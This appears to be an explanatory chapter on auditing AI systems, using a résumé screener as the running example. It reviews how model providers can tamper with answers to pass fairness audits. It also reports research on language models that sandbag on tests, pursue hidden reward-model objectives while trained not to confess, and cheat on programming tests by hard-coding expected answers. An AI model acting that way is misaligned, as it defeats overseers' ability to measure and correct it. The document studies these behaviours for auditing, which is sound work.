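An operator can also change its answers directly, and may need to change only a few to hide a gap between groups. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum number of changes as the gap to hide multiplied by the size of the smaller group. Suppose an auditor sends the screener 200 men's résumés and 200 women's, the true pass rates are 30% and 25%, and the rule allows a gap of 2 percentage points. The operator has to hide the other 3 points, which it can do by passing six more women (0.03 × 200).

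The auditor can include some résumés whose real results they already know, perhaps because an employer submitted them earlier. If the vendor changes 6 of 400 answers without recognising the known résumés, the auditor has about a 7% chance of catching a change with five known résumés and about a 53% chance with 50.

Godinot and colleagues propose having the vendor answer without knowing which answers the auditor will see. The vendor scores a large set of résumés, say 2,000, and the auditor retrieves 400 of the results with a cryptographic method that hides which ones they took. To remove 3 points from the gap in the whole set, the vendor would have to change 30 answers, which is still 1.5% of them. But the auditor's 400 might by chance show a wider gap than the full 2,000, so a vendor that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to change more answers. In experiments, this often roughly doubled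 the chance of detection, though the chance stayed very low when one group made up only 8% of the data. The doubling may also be optimistic, because it assumes a number of changes that would be enough for the vendor to pass, and fewer might do.

An auditor's private knowledge can help too. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if a platform gets too many of them wrong. They prove that this check fails if the platform knows what the auditor expects and some set of answers would look both fair and accurate, because the platform can give those answers. An auditor who tests the screener on a well-known public dataset therefore has little protection.

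Changing the model after the audit is harder to prevent. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage a vendor could do while keeping every answer the auditor saw. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with the same pass rates of 30% and 25%, and the auditor checks 400 of them. The vendor could widen the gap by passing the 700 rejected men and rejecting the 250 women who had passed, a total of 950 changes. Even if all 400 checks fell on these people, the vendor could still make 550 changes and widen the gap by 55 points. That is a worst case, and employers would soon notice a screener that passed men almost regardless of merit. In experiments with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases. Larger audits reduced the possible damage but didn't eliminate it.

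An auditor can check whether a language model service is running the model its provider claims. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service's responses with those of a trusted copy of the model, using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic so that the provider can't identify them. A provider might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, a case that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also analyses. If the provider diverts 5% of requests and the auditor can always recognise the substitute, 59 queries give a 95% chance of detecting it. If only one in ten of the substitute's responses is recognisable, the auditor needs about 600 queries for the same chance.

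Most of these defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that colludes with an auditor. Cryptographic proofs can show that a calculation is correct, but not that the auditor started from the model's real answers.

Decisions alone may contain no sign of tampering. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when a developer had reported a classifier's answer to a different input. Given one honest and one dishonest response, detectors that saw only the decisions picked out the dishonest one 50% of the time, no better than guessing, however many queries they had. On average, this rose to about 58% when they also saw the classifier's raw score, and to about 69% with access to all of its internal layers. These were small classifiers with five input features, so the figures may not apply to a large model.

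An auditor who can see only the screener's decisions should try to get some of them without the vendor's knowledge. If employers agree to mix test résumés in with their real applications, the auditor can send the same résumés through the vendor's test service and compare the decisions.

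## White-box access: what internals and records add

With access to the résumé screener's model and the vendor's records, an auditor may be able to find out why a career gap lowers an applicant's chances, look for faults that no applicant has triggered yet, and learn what the vendor already knew. Vendors have reasons to refuse this access, and auditors don't always know how to interpret what they get.

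### Grades of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | New question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Grey-box** | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible output | How close was this decision to going the other way? |
| **White-box** | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | What inside the model produced the decision, and what could the model do if someone modified it? |
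| **Outside-the-box** | Training data, development records, internal test results, staff | How did the vendor build and test the model, and what did it already know? |

Suppose the screener uses a language model that answers "pass" or "reject", choosing the word partly at random, and a certain résumé passes 90% of the time. A black-box auditor would have to submit that résumé about 380 times to estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points. If the vendor reveals the model's probability for each word, the auditor can read the 90% from a single run.

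*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a grade of access called "de facto white-box", in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through the developer's servers but can't copy the weights.

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box aren't standardized. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count retraining a model on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues require at least de facto white-box access for it. Charnock and colleagues also class a model's raw scores for each possible next word as grey-box, but Brundage and colleagues include them in a package they call black-box. An auditor's contract should therefore list the permitted operations instead of relying on these terms.

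### The argument for more access

Casper and colleagues note that nobody can try every input, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones will cause trouble. The auditor also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the difference matters if an attacker gets past the filter.

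Gradients make the search for failures more efficient. A gradient shows how much the output would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. Suppose the screener turns a résumé into 1,000 numbers before scoring it. An auditor who could change those numbers but saw only the score would need 1,001 runs to estimate the gradient, one for the original and one for each change. With the weights, a computer can calculate all 1,000 values for roughly the cost of a few runs. If the gradient values are *g* and the small changes are *d*, then:

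**new score ≈ old score + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀d₁₀₀₀**

The auditor can use the gradient to find the small change to the input that should lower the score most, then run the model to check. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts. One solution is to use the gradient to shortlist word swaps and then test each one.

Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients in open models, whose weights anyone can download, to find harmful inputs and then trying those inputs on the closed models. This shows that gradients are useful, but also that an auditor can get part of their benefit without white-box access. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, but argue that auditors need both kinds because they find different failures. Black-box attacks often read like ordinary sentences,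 while inputs found with gradients tend to look like gibberish. Black-box attacks probably matter more for a screener, since few applicants send gibberish unless they are trying to cheat.

Activations can give evidence about causes. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might suspect that a chatbot gives liberals and conservatives different answers. Querying the chatbot only gives the auditor examples. With the activations, the auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier could do this, the chatbot couldn't be fitting its answers to the user's politics.

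That reasoning is sound, but the condition is hard to establish, because one probe may fail where a better one would succeed. And even if a probe can recover applicants' gender from the screener's activations, the model may not use that information. To find out, the auditor would have to alter the part of the activations that carries gender and see whether the score changes.

Probes have also struggled with models designed to confuse them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability on a test. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag on certain tests, and it could give any of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining the models with transcripts, prompts and probes, without knowing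 which ones were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three of the other models. The probes did better than the black-box methods and correctly pointed to a sandbagger, but the double negatives caused false alarms.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little more on new examples, can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Later work strongly supports this. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make a language model forget hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge. The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly. After the most successful method, it answered 26%, about what guessing would give. The best of five attacks that used only prompts raised this to 28%,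 but the best attack that modified the model raised it to 66%. An auditor limited to prompts could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The model had probably kept most of the knowledge rather than learning the answers again through fine-tuning. Modifying the original model in the same ways raised its score only from 70% to 71%, and 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the forgetting.

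In the sandbagging contest, the examiners got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it also improved some of the harmless models, and the examiners still classified only two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning is thus better for learning what a model can do than for proving that someone hid it. Taylor and colleagues had trained their sandbagging models to do well whenever a prompt contained a password, and they warn that models that underperform for other reasons may be harder to restore.

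An auditor could use the same method on a screener that employers are allowed to retrain. If the vendor trained the model to ignore age, the auditor can check whether fine-tuning it on 20 of an employer's past hires undoes that training.

Development records help an auditor decide where to look. If the vendor tested the screener thoroughly on office workers but barely on nurses, the auditor can spend most of the budget testing it on nurses. Records can also connect a fault to a decision, such as hiring an unrepresentative group of people to rate the training examples, and show what the developer did about problems it found. Outside researchers who examined widely used training datasets have found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. An auditor still has to check that the records are true and complete.

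Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditor had, and that more thorough audits need more access. The first recommendation would be good even if internals proved less useful than they hope.

### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, is the best-known test of how much access helps auditors. The team gave a language model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model may have flaws that the language model can exploit.

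The researchers first trained their model on invented documents that described such flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams queried the model, searched its training data and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond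 to a topic a person can recognise.

The result can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, though it is often taken as evidence for white-box access. The training data included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited, so a team could find those documents with a well-chosen search. A fault that arises by accident would rarely come with such documents. Four teams are also a very small sample. If three were going to succeed whatever their access, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the team with queries alone was the one that failed.

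Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a rerun with AI agents in place of people. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading internals and a tool for searching the training data were both key to success, which makes it less likely that the data alone explains the result. The company had used the same model to develop the agents, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

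### Benchmarks with planted behaviours

AI agents have made larger comparisons possible because they can repeat an audit hundreds of times. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

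With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write varied text openings, which the model under examination continued outside its usual chat format. Tools for reading or altering activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Among models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, perhaps because they distracted the agent from more useful questions.

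This doesn't clearly favor ordinary access. Customers usually can't turn off the chat format in chat products, so an auditor would have to ask for that. An agent may also have the right evidence and not use it well. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. The agents had evidence from its internals that pointed to competitive programming, but they asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

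In some cases an auditor could learn as much by asking the model to explain itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this with 720 small models. Each made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some of the models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others:

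| | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest explanations** | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| **No training in explaining** | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| **False explanations** | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Gradients helped whether or not the explanations were honest. Other methods of inspecting the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues think these other methods mostly detect which facts the model has processed, while gradients show which facts change the decision.

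Gradients helped most when the auditor had little other information. When the auditor saw three decisions instead of ten, the advantage of gradients over decisions alone grew to about 10 percentage points in the two groups without honest explanations. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that extra queries often help more than extra access. An auditor who can send the screener thousands of résumés may learn little more from its gradients, but one who can send only a few dozen should ask for them.

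All these results depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the quirks appeared about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirks much more easily with some training methods than with others. They generally did much worse when a model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. The tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), these had beaten other interpretability methods in tests of secret-keeping. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help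 with natural ones.

Concealment makes a large difference too. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. In the sandbagging contest, where the other side was trying to fool them, the examiners never got more than two out of five right.

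### Internals as audit evidence

These mixed results support a common objection to white-box audits, that nobody understands a large model's internals well enough to base a conclusion on them.

Much of what white-box access allows doesn't depend on understanding the system's internals. An auditor who uses gradients to find a résumé that the screener wrongly rejects can show the rejection to anyone by running the screener. Similarly, an auditor who uses fine-tuning to bring back an ability can show it by running the fine-tuned model. In both cases, the auditor uses the internals to find the evidence, which is the system's behaviour.

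Interpretation can also supply leads. One AuditBench model had a bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the bias in 8 of 16, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers showed the bias. The auditor didn't strictly need the internals here, since two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, but an auditor doesn't know in advance which tool will work.

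Interpretation is much weaker as evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose half of all models have a hidden fault, and an auditor's tool finds half of the faults and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, the tool identifies 25 of the 50 faulty ones and clears the other 75, a third of which are faulty. Real tools also raise false alarms, and AuditBench doesn't measure how many, because the agent always makes ten guesses and at most a few can be right.

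An auditor can reasonably treat an unusual feature or a positive probe result as a lead to follow up. A clean result shouldn't carry much weight in an audit opinion until researchers know how often the tool misses the kind of fault the auditor is looking for.

### AI Assurance Levels

The auditor also has to tell readers how far to rely on the conclusion. On the scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose, each of the four levels leaves less for the auditor to take on trust:

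| Level | Typical access and time | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents; weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states about itself |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Grey-box access, extensive internal documents and staff interviews; months | That the parts examined are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
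| **AAL-3, high** | White-box access and the right to examine anything; several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous checks, including unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor can account for the company's computing power, and so could state that it had run no large undisclosed training projects. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company, or a government behind it, will cheat if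 it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need it.

In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is a low minimum, and they acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call such work an audit.

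The assurance level depends on more than access. Suppose the screener's vendor lets an auditor study the model's weights for a week. The auditor may learn a great deal about them without finding out whether employers use the same weights, whether the vendor runs another version for its largest customer, or whether it deleted the results of failed tests. An auditor with grey-box access, six months and permission to interview staff could be better able to answer all three questions. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined matches the one in use. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the company to pay the auditors.

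Time is often the scarcest of these resources. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations of a model. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, so deeper access would be of limited use.

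### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have reason to worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. An outsider who sees a model's output probabilities can sometimes work out its size and parts of its design. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The most serious risk is theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

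One way to protect a model's weights is structured access, in which the auditor sends analyses to the developer's servers and receives only the results. The developer could also give the auditor a mock model and mock data to practise on, then run the finished tests on the real ones. An auditor could still reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values, so Casper and colleagues suggest that developers be able to object to specific requests, with a process for settling the dispute.

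For analyses that need unrestricted access, auditors can work at the developer's offices on machines they can't take away. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities in person. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of what each auditor opened can further reduce the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues also argue that a developer's own staff may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since rival companies regularly recruit them. This argument is convincing for know-how but less so for weights, because each additional person or machine with access to the weights gives a thief another target.

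The auditor also needs to keep its tests secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass them. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can run the auditor's tests on the developer's model without showing either side the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The method also requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

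Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. A small vendor of hiring software could hardly afford that, but an audit of a single screener has much less to cover. Audits also take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the auditors and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each audit from scratch.

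Developers may also refuse because an auditor could discover poor performance or careless management and expose them to legal claims. An auditor can't easily tell this motive from a sincere concern about secrecy, but can offer safeguards and see whether the developer accepts them. If a company still refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditors in other fields already do. For example, if a screener vendor won't let an auditor read its test records even in the vendor's own office, the auditor has a reason to doubt the 75%.

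## From a system's behaviour to its effects on people

An auditor can't tell from the résumé screener's weights, training data and test records whether employers end up hiring better people, because that depends partly on what recruiters do with the scores. Two employers could use a screener with identical weights, but recruiters at one might read every résumé it rejects while recruiters at the other read none of them. A penalty for career gaps would then make little difference to an applicant at the first employer but could lose them the job at the second.

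### The chain from score to job

The screener affects an applicant through a chain with four links:

| Link | With the screener | Where an examiner can find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Model output** | The model gives a résumé a score of 72 | Tests on résumés that a panel has rated |
| **System action** | The software compares 72 with the cut-off and adds the applicant to a list | Code, settings and logs |
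| **Human response** | A recruiter opens the résumé and invites the applicant to an interview | Records of what recruiters open, and watching them work |
| **Outcome** | The applicant gets the job, and someone else doesn't | Employment records and interviews with applicants |

Evidence about one step between a system's behaviour and its effects on people can't establish the next, because each step depends on new factors. In hiring, for example, the employer chooses the cut-off, and recruiters may trust the list too much or ignore it. An applicant may turn the job down, or do badly in it because nobody trained them.

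A model's output can improve without improving outcomes for people. Suppose an employer with ten vacancies used to shortlist 150 of 1,000 applicants, including 60 of the 100 suitable ones. A new screening model shortlists 250, including 75 of the suitable ones, so the share of suitable applicants who are shortlisted rises from 60% to 75%. If managers choose well, they fill all ten jobs with suitable people from either list. If they choose almost at random, they now hire about three suitable people instead of four, because only 30% of the longer list is suitable, compared with 40% of the shorter one.

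People can also misplace the blame when something goes wrong along the chain. Kroll notes that people often blame human error for accidents with autonomous systems, even when the person involved had little real control. A vendor could similarly blame a recruiter for rejecting good applicants, even though the recruiter has 20 seconds for each résumé and sees only the score.

### How far published audits look

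In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed what they call system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other and with their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. About two-thirds of those proposed an auditing method instead of applying an existing one.

Those 58 documents set out to examine 33 qualities in total, with an average of seven per document. Technical performance was the most common, at 69%, followed by transparency at 57%. Davis and colleagues found only three qualities specific to integration. Compatibility (connected parts work together) appeared in 10.3% of the documents, completeness (a process has all the parts it needs) in 8.6%, and oversight (someone has clear authority over decisions and uses it) in 6.9%, or four documents. One of the four examined how social workers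 adjusted their own risk scores after seeing an algorithm's.

Many of the documents present measurements of a model as findings about a system. Davis and colleagues cite as an example an audit in which DeGrave and others examined AI systems that classify images of melanoma, a skin cancer. The audit reported only measures of the model, such as sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the model correctly identifies. A patient benefits from high sensitivity only if someone takes a usable photograph, a doctor acts on the result and treatment follows in time. By contrast, the auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics limited their work to a single product and stated what they left out.

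The review covers documents found by late 2024, so newer audits may look further. But these 58 were the ones that addressed integration, and audits in general probably do worse.

### A good prediction of the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) shows what an examiner can find by tracing a system's behaviour to its effects on people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a model that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care, using costs as a proxy for need. They examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had the model's inputs and scores, knew what it was designed to predict, and could compare its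 predictions with patients' later costs and medical records.

The model predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients.

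Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, competing demands from work and distrust of the health system. The model didn't use race as an input, so it would also have passed a test that checked whether changing a patient's recorded race changed the score.

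Suppose the manufacturer had claimed that the score predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, and an auditor had decided in advance that a difference below 5% was immaterial. The differences above are 3.0% and 4.4%, so the auditor could have approved the claim. More evidence of the same kind would only have made the auditor more confident. An assessor who asked whether the score identified the patients in greatest need would have reached a much less favourable conclusion.

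The researchers estimated how much this mattered by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only what each learned to predict. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model:

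| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total costs** | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| **Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays** | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| **Active chronic conditions** | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer who compared the models only on total costs would have chosen the first. That choice makes some sense, because the programmes exist partly to save money, and the researchers call the manufacturer's decision reasonable. But they also cite evidence that such programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises.

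Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If they had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score, it would have been 26.9%. An employer who expects recruiters to catch the screener's mistakes could run a similar comparison.

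The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Even this study measured only who needed help, not how much the programme helped them. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, but some very sick patients may gain less than others whose illness is easier to manage. The number of chronic conditions is a better proxy for benefit than cost is, but it doesn't measure benefit directly.

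### Low risk because of treatment

A model can also predict the right quantity accurately and still lead to a harmful decision. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

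The rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. Doctors on the project gave this explanation, and according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, they thought that asthma patients probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner. Their explanation was an informed judgement, and the project team didn't need to confirm every part of it to see that the rule was dangerous.

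About 11% of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets died. Suppose the death rate was 5% for asthma patients in intensive care but would have been 25% if they had stayed at home. Since the records contain almost no asthma patients who stayed at home, a model that predicts 5% is accurate, and a test on more patients from the same hospitals will confirm it. If a hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, asthma patients will die at five times the predicted rate. The hospital needs to know how much admission would reduce each patient's risk, which the model doesn't estimate.

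The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway because, although they knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks, they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

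Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model, which learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and they suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains those patterns too. Reading the model helped them notice the patterns, but they needed medical knowledge to judge which were safe to use.

The screener could mislead an employer in the same way. Suppose an employer gave new staff with career gaps a three-month training course, and they did well. A model trained on their results might give high scores to applicants with gaps. If the employer relied on those scores and cancelled the course, new staff with gaps could do worse than the model predicted.

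### Randomised rollout

To measure a system's effect, an examiner has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. In a randomised rollout, people are given the system at random, so large groups with and without it should be similar on average in every other way.

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, used this design to study AI voice agents that interviewed people for real jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports that the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main results compare the applications assigned to a human interviewer with those assigned to an AI interviewer, 53,660 in total. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

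Applicants with AI interviewers were 12% more likely to receive an offer. An earlier abstract, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports increases of 18% in job starts and 17% in 30-day retention among all applicants. Since starts and retention rose by nearly the same proportion, people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay 30 days as other new hires. This is some evidence that recruiters weren't simply accepting weaker applicants, although 30 days is a short time.

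Randomised experiments still rely on assumptions. The analysis has to keep people in the groups they were assigned to, including those who drop out, because the people who stay may differ between the groups. It also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which is doubtful when applicants compete for the same jobs. Suppose 900 of 10,000 applicants with human interviewers get offers, and 1,008 of 10,000 with AI interviewers do, which is 12% more. If the firm has only 1,908 jobs to fill, the AI group's extra offers came at the other group's expense, and giving everyone an AI interview would still produce 1,908 offers.

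The number of applicants needed is a practical obstacle. An examiner needs roughly 11,600 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between offer rates of 9% and about 10.1%. Few employers could run such a trial alone, but a vendor could combine results from many customers. Randomising may also be unacceptable. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data.

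### Before and after, with a control group

When an employer has already introduced a system everywhere, comparing results before and after can mislead an examiner. Suppose the share of new staff who resigned within a year was 40%, 36% and 32% in the three years before an employer bought the screener, and 30% in the year after. That 30% is below the earlier average of 36%, but the rate was already falling by 4 points a year and would have reached 28% if the trend had continued. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) warns of this kind of mistake, in which a system seems to help although outcomes are worse than the earlier trend would predict.

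Comparing results with the earlier trend, a method called interrupted time series, assumes that the trend would have continued. A control group can replace that assumption with a more plausible one. If resignations fell from 32% to 30% in branches that adopted the screener and from 33% to 28% in branches that didn't, the estimated effect is:

**(30 − 32) − (28 − 33) = +3 percentage points**

This method is called difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a weak job market that discouraged people from resigning. It assumes that the groups would have followed similar paths if neither had adopted the system, which *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of an AI programming tool, calls the parallel trends assumption. An examiner can check whether the groups followed similar paths before the system was adopted, but can't prove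 that they would have continued to. If the employer also raised pay in only one set of branches, the estimate will mix the effect of the raise with that of the system.

Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* to study an AI writing tool on the petition website Change.org. The site gave full access to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia, who served as the control group. Trends in the countries had been parallel before the launch.

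The tool increased the petitions' median length by about 54 words, or 49%, and made them more similar to one another. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive on average. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. This result is consistent with a small benefit or a larger harm, and provides no evidence of the improvement one might expect from better writing.

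Before the tool existed, features such as length had predicted which petitions would succeed. Perhaps a long petition used to show that its writer cared enough to spend time on it, but no longer did once software could produce one from a short description. The outcome measures are also limited, because a petition is meant to change somebody's decision, and a comment or ten signatures is only an early step towards that.

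The estimates are of the effect of having access to the tool. Corpus and colleagues estimate that writers used it for more than half of the petitions they wrote with access. If access had no effect on the other petitions, the effect on those written using the tool would be larger than the average effect of access, but less than twice as large.

### Following the people affected

Follow-up means finding out what happened to people later, including those the system rejected. The examiner must find most of them or assume that the missing ones resemble the rest. The recorded outcomes must also measure what the examiner takes them to measure. To conclude that the system caused a difference, the examiner needs to compare groups that would have had similar outcomes without it.

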